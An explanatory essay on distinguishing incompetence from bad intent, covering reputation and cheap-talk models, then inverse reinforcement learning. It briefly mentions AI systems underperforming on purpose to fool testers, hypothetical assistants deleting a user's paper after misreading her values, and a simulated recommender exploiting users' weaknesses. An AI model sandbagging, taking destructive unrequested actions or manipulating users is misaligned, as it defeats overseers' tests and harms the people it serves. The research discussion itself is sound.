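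$$9p > 1 - p, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > 0.1$$

The town should therefore take the precaution at a 27% probability that she is a knave, even though she is nearly three times as likely to be a fool. More generally, if wrongly acting against a fool does harm $c$ and wrongly trusting a knave does harm $m$, acting is justified when the probability that someone is a knave exceeds $c/(c+m)$.

Different responses have different thresholds. The costs below are invented and comparable only within each row. The last two columns use the two probabilities from the start, one after the official's refusal alone and the other after the neighbour learned that the official carried her furniture upstairs every spring.

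| Response | Cost if she is a fool | Cost of holding back if she is a knave | Threshold | At 27% | At 79% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require a second signature | 1 | 9 | 10% | Yes | Yes |
| Dismiss her rather than retrain her | 1 | 1 | 50% | No | Yes |
| Prosecute her | 10 | 1 | 91% | No | No |

The town can believe that she is probably a fool, say so, and still require the second signature. Hanlon's razor is advice about what to believe, so a resident who follows it has no reason to oppose the precaution. With these costs, the precaution was worthwhile even before she refused anything, because the neighbour initially thought that one official in five was a knave. The same reasoning supports requiring second signatures from every official. A second signature may also catch an honest mistake in a sum. It then costs less than 1 when the official is a fool, which lowers the threshold further.

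People may also be quick to suspect one another because wrongly trusting someone can do more harm than wrongly suspecting them. Clark (2023) gives the example of a rustle that might be a predator. Mistaking the wind for a predator wastes a little effort, but the opposite mistake can be fatal, so unexpected noises put people on edge even though most are harmless. Someone who jumps at a rustle may be overestimating the danger or only taking a small danger seriously. We can't tell which from the jump, just as we couldn't tell from the official's refusal how likely she thought a flood was.

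This defence justifies precautions better than it justifies opinions. Participants who read a story and predicted what a character would do risked nothing by guessing too kindly, so the danger of trusting a knave gave them no reason to expect the worst. They may have carried over a habit that is useful elsewhere. Through the same habit, a town that rightly asks for a second signature at 27% could come to talk about the official as though the figure were 90%, and then dismiss her.

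Open suspicion can also make the evidence harder to interpret. Fein and Hilton warn that suspicious people may become cold and guarded, and that the people they suspect may then behave strangely, which seems to confirm the suspicion. The official may start avoiding the residents after they accuse her, but a fool might do that as readily as a knave. Requiring every official to get a second signature avoids accusing anyone, so her later conduct remains easier to interpret.

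## What happens when a knave can pose as a fool?

So far the official has made her choices without thinking about the verdict. But if she is a knave and knows that the town retrains fools and dismisses knaves, she has a reason to act like a fool. The probability that a knave takes a given action then depends partly on how she expects the town to interpret it. If every knave copied the fools perfectly, the town could not tell knaves from fools by watching them.

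A knave who never stops copying a fool never gets what she wants. Economists have studied when she gains more by keeping up the act than by dropping it.

### An enemy who tells the truth

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. Suppose the town hires an adviser who always knows whether a project is sound. The adviser may be a friend, who wants the town to decide well and tells it the truth, or an enemy, who wants it to decide badly. The town can't tell which it has hired, but after each decision it finds out whether the advice was right.

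Since friends never err here, a single lie exposes an enemy, so he should save it for a decision that matters. If a decision worth 1 to him comes this year and one worth 10 comes next year, lying now gains him 1 but gives up the chance of 10, so he tells the truth this year and lies next year. He has no reason to protect his reputation at the last decision, because it will be worth nothing to him afterwards.

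The town can foresee this. Suppose friends and enemies are equally common, and every enemy tells the truth about the small decision. The adviser is then as likely as not to lie about the large one, so the town may as well ignore him, and an enemy gains nothing by waiting. Now suppose half of all enemies are impatient and lie about the small decision. Two-thirds of the advisers who tell the truth about it are then friends, so the town has reason to listen, and the patient enemies can deceive it.

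A good record is therefore evidence of good aims only if some knaves would have spoiled theirs by now. Sobel's theory explains how people can become credible through reliable service, without a binding contract, and when they gain by exploiting that credibility. Twenty years of managing small budgets honestly is little evidence of what the official will do with the money for a flood wall, if a knave who wanted that money would have managed the small budgets honestly too.

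### When honest advisers also err

Benabou and Laroque's *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets* extends Sobel's model to advisers who have imperfect private information about shares and can profit from the effect of their announcements on the price. Someone who owns shares in a company might predict that they will rise, sell to the people who believe him, and later say that the company disappointed him too. Because honest forecasters are sometimes wrong, his lie can pass for an honest mistake.

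Suppose the town thinks an adviser is equally likely to be honest or an opportunist, and that honest advisers are right 80% of the time and opportunists 50%. A wrong forecast multiplies the odds of honesty by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, so the probability that he is honest falls from 50% to about 29%. The table shows how this probability depends on the accuracy of honest advisers.

| Accuracy of honest advisers | Chance he is honest after one wrong forecast | After two in a row | After three in a row |
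|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 95% | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 29% | 14% | 6% |
| 60% | 44% | 39% | 34% |

If honest advisers never erred, one wrong forecast would be enough to identify a knave. But even honest advisers often get flood forecasts wrong, so a knave can pass off a deliberate error as a mistake much more easily when forecasting floods than when adding up a budget.

Each correct forecast multiplies the odds of honesty by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, so two correct forecasts slightly more than make up for a wrong one. An opportunist with an honest adviser's information can therefore lie in two forecasts out of nine and still be right about two-thirds of the time. A town that expects opportunists to be right only half the time won't, on average, lose faith in him. A town that knew how often such people lie would eventually identify him, but it would typically need about 60 forecasts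 to become 95% sure he was an opportunist, compared with about 13 for one who is right half the time. At one forecast a year, he would retire long before then. Benabou and Laroque concluded that opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever fully finding them out.

### Playing the fool

An adviser who is right only half the time could also be honest but incompetent. If fools and opportunists are equally inaccurate, the town can't tell them apart by counting errors. The adviser's errors are reason enough to stop listening to him, but they don't show whether the town should prosecute him.

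A knave may deliberately encourage this ambiguity. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) modelled a spy whose target knows the spy is an adversary, but not whether the spy has a secret source. The spy waits before using what it learns so that it seems ignorant, and the target then acts more openly. The official could do something similar by reading the full river records at home and quoting only the short ones at work.

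She could also fake clumsiness. In the savings-account test, the able but half-hearted official could deliberately choose badly until she was right only 55% of the time instead of 90%. The town would then put her concern for its projects at about 2 instead of 0.18, eleven times too high. Since each bad choice costs her 1, this would cost her about 35 over 100 choices, which is cheap if it saves her post. The town can make the pretence more expensive by raising the stakes of the test, or by looking at work where she wants to seem able, such as the accounts she keeps for private clients. (AI systems that underperform on purpose would raise a similar problem for whoever tests them.)

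Posing as a fool helps a knave only if the town treats fools more gently than knaves. If the town instead dismissed every adviser who got at least three of ten forecasts wrong, whatever the reason, nobody would gain by posing as a fool. That rule would remove about 95% of the advisers who are right half the time, but also about 32% of the honest advisers who are right 80% of the time.

### Good advisers who lie to look good

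An honest agent who knows that others are judging her may change her behaviour too. Suppose the town asks an engineer each year whether it needs a new wall. A builder pays some engineers to recommend a wall regardless of the flood risk. An honest engineer who finds that the town needs a wall will give the same recommendation as they do.

In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) showed that an adviser may lie even if she cares only about the quality of the decisions she advises on. His example is a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she says so, the policy maker will think it more likely that she is racist and discount her advice on other subjects. She may therefore recommend affirmative action so that the policy maker will listen to her later.

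Suppose half of the engineers are honest, a survey gives them the right answer 80% of the time, and floods are as likely as not. If the engineers in the builder's pay always say "build", the town should draw these conclusions:

| Advice and outcome | Chance that the engineer is honest |
|---|---|
| "Don't build" | 100% |
| "Build", and the river rises | 44% |
| "Build", and the river stays low | 17% |

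The adviser's reputation falls from 50% to 44% when she tells the truth and the flood then comes as she predicted. In Morris's full model, bad advisers sometimes give the unsuspicious answer too, to protect their reputations, but the suspicious answer still lowers an adviser's reputation whatever happens afterwards.

If later decisions matter enough to the honest engineer, she will be tempted to say "don't build" whatever the survey shows. The more often she does this, the less the town learns from hearing it, and the less a corrupt engineer gains by saying "build", because the town has stopped believing that advice too. Morris proved that when the future is important enough, the advice carries no information at all. The honest engineer then can't distinguish herself from the corrupt ones, because she wants to so strongly. This complete loss is guaranteed only when the current decision is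 relatively unimportant, which is also when losing the advice does the least damage.

The distortion depends on which kind of bad adviser the town fears, and Morris (1997), an earlier working paper, compared several. If the town fears advisers who lean a known way, good ones always have a reputational reason to lean the other way, so a town that suspects its engineers of taking bribes may miss sound recommendations to build. If it fears honest fools, good advisers have a reason to hide only very surprising findings, such as a warning about a flood nobody expected, because people with poor information are more likely to hear good things about crazy schemes. If it fears enemies who lean no particular way, a good adviser best protects their reputation by telling the truth.

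#### The mechanic nobody hires

Reputation can do great damage even when nearly everybody is honest. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) presents a model in which concern for looking good destroys everything the two sides could have gained from dealing with each other. *Reputation in Markets* (Wolitzky, 2024) explains the model with a mechanic whose customers can't tell what their cars need. Half the cars need a tune-up and half need a new engine. A good mechanic wants what the customer wants, while a bad one always replaces the engine. New customers can see which repairs the mechanic has done, but not what those cars needed.

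Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to a customer, the wrong one is worth −2, and one mechanic in a hundred is bad. Bad mechanics replace every engine, and good mechanics replace half if they work honestly, so each replacement doubles the odds that a mechanic is bad. Customers stop coming when the chance that he is bad exceeds two-thirds, which happens after eight replacements in a row.

Suppose a good mechanic has replaced seven engines in a row, and his next customer really does need a new engine. If he replaces it, he will never work again, but a useless tune-up would prove that he isn't a bad mechanic. He will prefer the tune-up if he values each future job at more than three-quarters of the one before and customers always hire a mechanic who has proved himself. Customers can predict that after seven engines, a good mechanic will do a tune-up and a bad one will replace the engine, whatever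 the car needs, so they stay away. The good mechanic then has the same reason to do a tune-up after six engines, so customers stay away at six as well. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, back to the first customer, so nobody ever hires him.

If we drop the assumption that customers always hire a mechanic who has proved himself, the mechanic may get some work, but his gains still shrink towards zero as he becomes more patient. A few mechanics who always do the right repair, regardless of their reputations, don't help much either. With these payoffs, customers are sure to hire only if more than a third of all mechanics are like this.

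*When is Reputation Bad?* finds two key conditions for such a collapse: customers can walk away, and anything that would make them want to stay might also be a sign of a bad mechanic. Ely and Välimäki showed that the loss can be avoided when everyone involved has long-run aims. A town that will need engineers for decades is therefore better placed than a motorist passing through, because it has its own reasons to risk hiring someone to learn about them.

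The experimental evidence is mixed. Soraperra, Suvorov and colleagues (2019), in *Doing Bad to Look Good*, had sellers choose between a major repair, which always paid the seller more, and a minor one, which was usually what the buyer needed. When the buyer needed the major repair, choosing the minor one left both worse off. Sellers did this 34% of the time if buyers could reward them afterwards, but 4% if buyers only learned who they were. The same paper reports that an earlier experiment by Grosskopf and Sarin, which followed the mechanic model more closely, found that reputation had no significant effect, good or bad.

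Reputation also restrains real garages. In *What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market?*, Rasch and Waibel (2015) used the German Automobile Association's checks on garages and found that garages had more incentive to overcharge if they cared little about their reputation or were in financial trouble, and less if they were more competent. Reputation's restraint on overcharging is a real benefit, but figures on overcharging don't show how many honest garages skimp on expensive repairs to avoid looking greedy.

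### Should voters look for good aims or competence?

Voters judge officials on their records, so elections can have the effects that Morris found in advice. Bad officials behave better to stay in office, and voters learn who is bad. He calls these the discipline effect and the sorting effect. Good officials may also avoid sound policies that look suspicious. Discipline can interfere with sorting, because a knave who fears the next election behaves like a good official. In their last term, officials no longer need votes and can act on their own values, so the town depends on having selected good people.

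Some invented numbers show what is at stake in the selection. A well-meaning but clumsy candidate would make the right decision for the town 60% of the time. An able candidate gets what she wants 90% of the time, but her aims agree with the town's on only a fraction $s$ of decisions. On the rest, the town gets what it wants only when she slips up. The able candidate is the better choice when

$$0.9s + 0.1(1-s) > 0.6, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad s > 0.625$$

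Making her more skilled hardly helps. Even if she never made a mistake, she would have to agree with the town on more than 60% of decisions, because she would use the extra skill against it on the rest.

Elections can make up for some bad aims. If she agrees with the town on half of all decisions, she is the better choice only if fear of the voters makes her serve it on more than a quarter of the rest. This is plausible for roads, which everybody uses, but less so for a flood wall, whose value nobody sees until the river rises. Voters therefore have reason to care most about good aims in final terms and in posts where failures stay hidden for years. They can give more weight to competence where results appear quickly. Delgado-Vega and Schneider (2024) studied a related problem, in which someone can partly influence whether a friend or an enemy holds power, and found that the best plan starts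 by trying to keep the enemy out.

Incentives may also be better at producing effort than at revealing aims. Wolitzky describes a model by the economist Bengt Holmström in which people work hard because employers don't yet know how able they are. They work less as employers make up their minds, so the incentive is strongest for newcomers. This concern for reputation helps the employer, because people have to do more of the job to look able. But wanting to look clever can also distort advice. In a model by Scharfstein and Stein, a financial adviser has a reason to recommend whatever everyone already expects to be right, because clever advisers are more likely to recommend it.

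### Remedies and their limits

Random checks can make lying unprofitable. If a lie gains an adviser 9 and the penalty for a proven lie is 50, checking more than 18% of decisions deters it. The checks have to be unpredictable, or he will be honest only when he expects one. They fail when no penalty the town can impose outweighs the gain, as may be the case for an enemy who has waited years for one decision. They also fail when an inspector can show that advice was wrong but not that the adviser knew it. Morris notes that concern for reputation could keep advisers honest if they could prove afterwards what they had observed, but an expert's impressions are rarely easy to document.

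It may be better to check whether a question could be answered than whether the answer was right. *I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2018) models experts who don't like to admit ignorance and are asked questions that may have no answer. In the model, checking features of the problem that a good expert would have noticed encouraged honesty more than checking whether predictions came true. The town could ask an outside hydrologist whether five years of river records can support any forecast. If they can't, an official who used them to declare the town safe would fail this check even if the river stayed low.

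Another remedy is to pay advisers for accuracy. If lying lowers an adviser's chance of being right from 80% to 20%, a bonus of more than 15 for each correct forecast outweighs a gain of 9 from the lie. The town has to know roughly how much the adviser could gain by lying, and be able to outbid it. Simple bonuses also work badly for rare events. Suppose floods come one year in ten and the engineer's instruments are right 80% of the time. When they point to a flood, its probability is only about 31%, so an engineer who earns a bonus for being right will predict a dry year, and the town won't learn that the risk has tripled. Paying for the accuracy of stated probabilities avoids this problem, but a knave who tells the truth for money has the same record as a friend, so the town still won't know what the adviser would do without the bonus.

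A rule can sometimes remove the gain from deception. Gelsomini's *Public Disclosure by ‘Small’ Traders* examines an American rule that makes company directors and officers give up profits from reversing a trade within six months. In the model, this prevents uninformed traders from moving a price by pretending to know something, but it can also deter reversals that would have brought the price closer to the true value. Requiring traders to disclose their purchases doesn't prevent the deception on its own, because a trader who knows nothing can buy, announce the purchase, and sell once others follow.

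A long record can show who gains from an adviser's errors. A fool's errors might favour her own interests half the time, and a knave's nine times in ten. Each error in her favour then multiplies the odds that she is a knave by 1.8, and five in a row multiply them by about 19. An error against her interests divides the odds by five, so a clever knave will deliberately make a few small ones. The town should therefore weight errors by how much she gained or lost. Honest errors can also fall mostly in one direction. For example, anyone with only the short river records would have underestimated floods and so saved money. The town can allow for this by comparing her with officials who had the same records but nothing to gain.

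Longer records don't always help. *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory* considers customers who can see only the mechanic's recent repairs. The market still collapses if they see many repairs, and it survives if they see few, but only because they then never learn enough to change their decisions. No length in between avoids both problems. Records of forecasts also need to include when an expert stayed silent. In the model of experts and quacks in *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk* (Smirnov and Starkov, 2026), any prediction hurts an analyst's reputation in the short run, and later ones hurt it more, while staying silent gradually improves it.

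If the town openly counts who gains from each error, an honest engineer who lives by the river may hesitate to recommend a wall that would protect her own house. The town can avoid this problem by asking someone who lives on the hill instead. Counting errors won't expose an enemy who plans to lie only once until it is too late, so the largest decisions should need a second signature from someone the enemy would have to deceive or bribe separately.

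## Can a machine learn values and mistakes together?

Suppose the town wants software to draft its budgets and trains it on the official's last twenty years of decisions. She isn't trying to deceive anybody, but the software must still work out which decisions served her aims and which were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that it can't do this from her record alone. It needs further assumptions, which researchers have tried to supply in several ways.

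### Working backwards from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function and a machine learns a policy that earns a lot of reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for it in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they wanted models of how people and animals learn, and reward functions that would let machines do well at particular tasks. They also thought that a reward function often describes behaviour much more briefly than a policy does. A driver's reward function, for example, might be "get there quickly and don't hit anything", which also applies to roads where nobody has recorded the driver's steering.

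The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that most of these algorithms repeat two steps. The algorithm works out how someone with a guessed reward function would behave, then adjusts the guess so that the predicted behaviour is closer to the recorded behaviour.

To infer rewards from behaviour, an algorithm needs a rule that predicts behaviour from rewards. Ng and Russell assumed that the agent behaves optimally. Under that assumption, a mistake has zero probability given the agent's true reward function, so a single mistake can rule out the true reward function. Later algorithms mostly assumed noisy rationality, or a related model called maximum causal entropy, in which the agent gives up some reward to choose more randomly. Both models allow for mistakes without requiring a list of human failings.

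How much the rule matters depends on what the reward function is for. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between imitating someone and finding out what they want. The inferred rewards need to match a driver's motives if an engineer wants a machine to serve the driver, but not if the engineer only wants a car to park like an expert.

### Why prediction isn't enough

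In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagines a machine that has unlimited computing power and knows what a person would do in any situation. The machine only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thinks even this problem is wide open. Existing methods can handle driving from one place to another, where people are nearly rational and their errors look like noise, but he doubts they can handle designing a city or running a company.

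A machine that follows a perfectly accurate model of the official will repeat her mistakes. Engineers usually improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but that alone won't make the machine do better than she did. The machine also needs a model of her errors to separate the habits it should drop from those it should keep. Christiano calls this model of her errors "the main affair" because it determines everything the machine does differently from her.

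The model that predicts a person's behaviour most accurately can be wrong about what the person wants. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the real goal could predict every day correctly, but if it is slightly wrong about how the work leads to the goal and mispredicts two days, it scores worse.

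### A procrastinator misread

Steinhardt and Evans described Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. Working gives her a reward of −1, and finishing gives her a reward of $R$, which shrinks very slightly with each day's delay. She waits for eight days and does the work on the ninth. They gave her behaviour to a program that modelled her as noisily rational, with an unknown amount of noise.

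If the task is worth doing, working today is always slightly better than working tomorrow, so a noisily rational agent would wait at most half the time. The probability of waiting six days in a row is then at most 1 in 64. If the task isn't worth doing, an agent who chooses reliably will almost always wait. Six days of waiting can therefore raise the odds that Alice doesn't care by a factor of about 64 or more. By that point, the program was very confident that the task was worth less to her than the effort of doing it. A digital assistant that trusted this conclusion might try to help by deleting the paper from her calendar.

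Then Alice finished the paper. A reliable agent would have written it on the first day if she cared about it, and never if she didn't. The program therefore inferred that Alice chose largely at random, and its estimate of $R$ returned to roughly where it started.

Now suppose that Alice is a hyperbolic discounter, who gives an outcome $d$ days away a weight of $1/(1+d)$. The paper is worth 2.5 to her, and she gets this reward the day after she does the work. Ignoring the tiny penalty for delay, each morning she compares

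$$\text{today: } -1 + \tfrac{2.5}{2} = 0.25 \qquad \text{tomorrow: } -\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{2.5}{3} \approx 0.33$$

Alice decides to work tomorrow, and the next morning she makes the same comparison. On the ninth day she can't put it off, and since 0.25 is better than nothing, she does the work. She valued the paper at two and a half times the effort it required all along. When Steinhardt and Evans included hyperbolic discounting as a possibility in their program, it never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring.

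Assuming the wrong bias can also mislead a machine. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, imagine a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses it. A machine that instead attributed the delay to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

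### Inferring tastes and biases jointly

If researchers know which biases people tend to have, they can include them all in a model and let the machine infer which ones apply. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. Their program considers an agent's utilities $U$, beliefs $b$, strength of discounting $k$ and reliability $\alpha$, as well as its type $Y$, and applies Bayes' rule to all of them at once:

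$$P(U,b,Y,k,\alpha \mid \text{acts}) \propto P(\text{acts} \mid U,b,Y,k,\alpha)\;P(U,b,Y,k,\alpha)$$

The normative assumptions enter through the last factor, the prior. The agent's type specifies whether it discounts hyperbolically and, if so, whether it is naive or sophisticated. A naive agent heading for a vegetarian café takes the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and gives in to temptation there. A sophisticated agent foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

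In Evans and colleagues' main example, an agent makes three trips. It eats at the doughnut shop twice and once takes a detour to eat at the café. A program that doesn't model temptation infers that the agent prefers doughnuts and treats the café trip as noise. Evans and colleagues' program gives a 59% probability that the agent prefers the café, because it can explain the detour as a way of avoiding temptation. This figure rises if the program initially assigns a lower probability to very noisy choices.

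Evans and colleagues asked 50 people to judge the same three trips, and 54% thought that the agent preferred the café. The margin of error included an even split, so the people and the program agreed mainly in that both were close to undecided. The agent was fictional, so the experiment could not show who was right. In another experiment, people saw only the detour and learned that a noodle shop on the way was closed. Some suggested that the agent had been heading there without knowing it was closed, and the program also gave this explanation more weight than temptation.

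The same approach can handle plans that fail. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Tan, Mann and colleagues model agents that search for a plan, carry out part of it and then plan again. An agent that reaches a dead end may not have looked far enough ahead, so the observer needn't conclude that it wanted to be there.

### Learning the planner from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner itself, using a neural network that takes a maze and a reward function and produces a policy. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they still had to assume something about the demonstrator, the agent whose behaviour the machine learns from. They assumed that it plans in the same way in similar mazes. They also gave one version of their program the demonstrator's true rewards for some of the mazes, much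 as the town could use savings accounts as a benchmark for the official. For the other version, they assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal. They first trained the network to imitate simulated rational agents, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together to fit the demonstrator's behaviour.

Shah and colleagues tested these programs on 12 simulated demonstrators, including hyperbolic discounters, short-sighted agents, and overconfident and underconfident agents. Each program received 8,000 demonstrations in mazes of 14 by 14 squares. The table shows what share of the maximum possible reward the demonstrator would get if a machine planned optimally for the inferred reward function.

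| How the program treats the demonstrator | Average of all 12 | Perfectly rational demonstrator | Noisily rational demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes perfect rationality | 67% | 87% | 9% |
| Assumes noisy rationality | 80% | 74% | 91% |
| Learns the planner where it knows the rewards | 90% | 87% | 91% |
| Learns both together, starting from rationality | 86% | 89% | 91% |
| Learns both together, starting from nothing | 3% | 3% | 3% |
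| Assumes perfect rationality, with an exact planner | 72% | 98% | 9% |

Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming one. But the first five programs all used the neural network, which only approximates good planning. Replacing the network with an exact planner raised the score to 98% when the demonstrator was perfectly rational, a bigger gain than learning had brought. The exact planner's score fell to 9%, however, when the demonstrator's choices were merely noisy. Shah and colleagues concluded that researchers would need a compromise between flexible learning and built-in knowledge of human biases.

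The program that started from nothing was the best predictor of all, but it learned almost nothing about what the demonstrator wanted. In new mazes, it predicted the rational demonstrator's moves correctly 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the program that started from rationality.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) instead assumes a known limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best policy, and keeps every reward function under which the demonstrator stays within that limit. Suppose the official chooses roads over a wall, and the town is sure that her choices never fall short of her best option by more than 1. It can conclude that she values the wall at no more than 1 above the roads. If a trainee whose choices might fall short by 10 made the same decision, the town could conclude only that the difference is at most 10. This method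 doesn't need a model of how people err, but somebody has to supply the limits, and a limit that is too strict could exclude the demonstrator's true values.

A person's skill can also vary within one task. Somebody who shows a robot how to carry coffee may pay close attention to the cup and forget about the laptop underneath. The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) asks for more demonstrations focused on whatever the first ones left unclear. It assumes that the person wants the same thing throughout but is more reliable about a feature after someone has drawn attention to it, so carelessness about the laptop in the first demonstration is only weak evidence that the person doesn't mind spilling coffee on it. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) focuses on inferring the biases themselves. Abdel Sadek and colleagues drop the assumption, common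 in earlier work, that the person's policy stays fixed while the machine watches.

### What a comparison measures

Many machines, including language models, learn from people who say which of two examples of behaviour is better. To infer a reward function from these answers, engineers need a model of how people choose, and have usually assumed that people tend to prefer the example with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) propose in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people instead judge the quality of the decisions.

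Suppose each step in a maze costs 1. One video clip shows two steps towards the exit and another shows two steps away from it. Both have a total of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will have no preference. Knox and colleagues' model compares the regret of the moves in each clip instead:

$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\mathrm{regret}(1)-\mathrm{regret}(2)}}$$

The steps towards the exit have no regret, so this model predicts that people will usually prefer them.

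The usual model also has an ambiguity that could be disastrous. If we add 2 to the reward for every step, each step earns 1 instead of losing 1. The totals of two equally long clips rise by the same amount, so the model still predicts the same answers. But a machine that gains from every step will avoid the exit forever. Regret reflects the change, because the best moves are now different. Knox and colleagues proved that with unlimited comparisons, their model recovers a reward function with the right set of best policies, and that the usual model doesn't always do so.

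They then collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people who had learned to steer a simulated delivery van. Reaching the destination earned 50 and hitting a sheep lost 50. The regret model predicted people's answers slightly better, with an average log loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the usual model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses are roughly equivalent to giving people's actual answers probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50%. With large sets of comparisons, both models led to near-optimal driving, but with small sets the regret model did so more often. The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best moves, so it may do worse where they lack expertise.

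Knox and colleagues also discarded the answers of anyone who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, because they took this as a sign of confusion or inattention. They were probably right, but they had to decide for themselves, before any algorithm processed the data, that these people were fools rather than knaves.

### How wrong can the model be?

All these models of people are too simple, so it matters how much a wrong one distorts the result. Let $f$ be the rule by which the machine thinks that values lead to behaviour, and let $g$ be the agent's real rule. In Skalse and Abate's framework, an agent with values $R^*$ behaves according to $g(R^*)$, and the machine settles on some $\hat{R}$ that explains this behaviour by its own rule:

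$$f(\hat{R}) = g(R^*)$$

The mistake is harmless if $\hat{R}$ ranks all policies in the same order as $R^*$. Skalse and Abate proved that this happens only when the agent acts exactly as $f$ predicts for some reward function with the same ranking as $R^*$. Some mistakes meet this condition. For example, if a noisily rational agent is twice as reliable as the machine assumes, the machine infers rewards twice as large as the true ones, and the ranking doesn't change.

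Human biases rarely match a model exactly, so Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, asked when the inferred values would be approximately right. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the two rank all policies in the same order. They found that even a very slightly wrong model of behaviour can cause very large errors in the inferred reward function.

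Suppose the official would choose the better of two projects 51% of the time, but a slight tendency to pick whichever comes first on the list reduces this to 49%. Her behaviour has changed by only two percentage points, but a machine with no information about the list will infer that she prefers the worse project, which is at a distance of 1 from her real values. Ignoring such a faint preference isn't safe either, because an official who cares a great deal but is very bad at comparing projects would also choose the better one only slightly more than half the time.

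Even a machine with exactly the right model of a bias may not learn enough to help. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* gives the example of a naive hyperbolic discounter considering joining a gym. Her rewards are −1 for joining, −16 for exercising, and 30 for the benefits afterwards. At home, she values joining and exercising at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she joins. At the gym, she values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home.

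A man might discount in the same way but like being a member, which is worth 1 to him. He loses only 1 by exercising, but gets no benefit from it. At home, joining is worth 1 to him, because he plans to skip the exercise. At the gym, exercising is worth −1. At each choice, the gap in value between his options is the same as for the woman, so if both are noisily rational they will make the same slips equally often. But a patient adviser who added up the rewards without discounting would urge her to exercise, for a total of 13, and advise him not to.

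The paper proves that this problem arises in almost every environment. Under exponential discounting, each extra day of delay reduces an outcome's weight by the same fraction, so people never reverse their plans merely because time has passed. For any reward function, there is another that leads a hyperbolic discounter to behave the same way but has different best policies under exponential discounting. (The proof excludes cases where both forms of discounting give the same weight to the next step.) To choose between these reward functions, a machine needs evidence beyond the behaviour it has observed, such as what the two people say about their health.

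### When a mistake is informative

Biases can also make values easier to infer. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated agents with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control. In small, randomly generated environments, seven of the eight revealed more about an agent's values than perfect rationality did, provided the bias had a suitable strength and the machine knew exactly what the bias was.

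Mistakes can make people's values easier to infer, because rational people with different values may behave identically. In a driving simulation, Chan and colleagues gave each driver one of four sets of values, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. Drivers who looked seven steps ahead all merged between two other cars, so the machine learned almost nothing about which values a driver had. When drivers looked only three steps ahead, those who cared most about speed overtook by going off the road. On average, this left the machine about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two sets of values instead of four.

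Chan and colleagues found that when a machine wrongly assumed a biased agent was noisily rational, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial opinion. But getting the type of bias right often helped a lot, even when the machine was wrong about how strong the bias was. This is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's result, though the two are compatible, because Skalse and Abate required the inference to be accurate for every reward function the agent might have, while Chan and colleagues averaged over a limited set of environments. Chan and colleagues simulated all their agents, since researchers can't look up a real person's reward function to check the answer.

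### Learning weaknesses before values

A machine that knows how people go wrong can also exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a system that recommends one video a day out of 1,000 and succeeds if the user watches it to the end. Five features of each video, such as its genre, appeal to users' tastes, and another five, such as cliffhangers, play on their weaknesses. Let $\Delta_R$ be the distance between a video and the user's tastes, and $\Delta_p$ its distance from the user's weaknesses. The two quantities of interest are

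$$P(\text{finishes}) = e^{-\Delta_R^2-\Delta_p^2}, \qquad \text{benefit to user} = 10 - 100\,\Delta_R^2$$

The benefit is measured relative to whatever else the user might have done with the time. A video with $\Delta_R^2 = 0.05$ and $\Delta_p^2 = 0.75$ benefits the user by 5, but the user has only a 45% chance of finishing it. The system will instead recommend a video with $\Delta_R^2 = 0.15$ and $\Delta_p^2 = 0.1$, which the user has a 78% chance of finishing but which leaves them worse off by 5.

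Across 150 simulated users, a system that knew both their tastes and their weaknesses got them to finish 77% of its videos on average and left them worse off by about 2.4. A system that chose whatever each user would most enjoy got them to finish only 46% but left them better off by about 3. A system that knew only tastes did the least harm at first, then did more as it discovered people's weaknesses. One that knew only weaknesses began by exploiting them as much as it could and improved as it learned what people liked. Over time, these two systems became about as harmful as the one that knew both tastes and weaknesses from the start.

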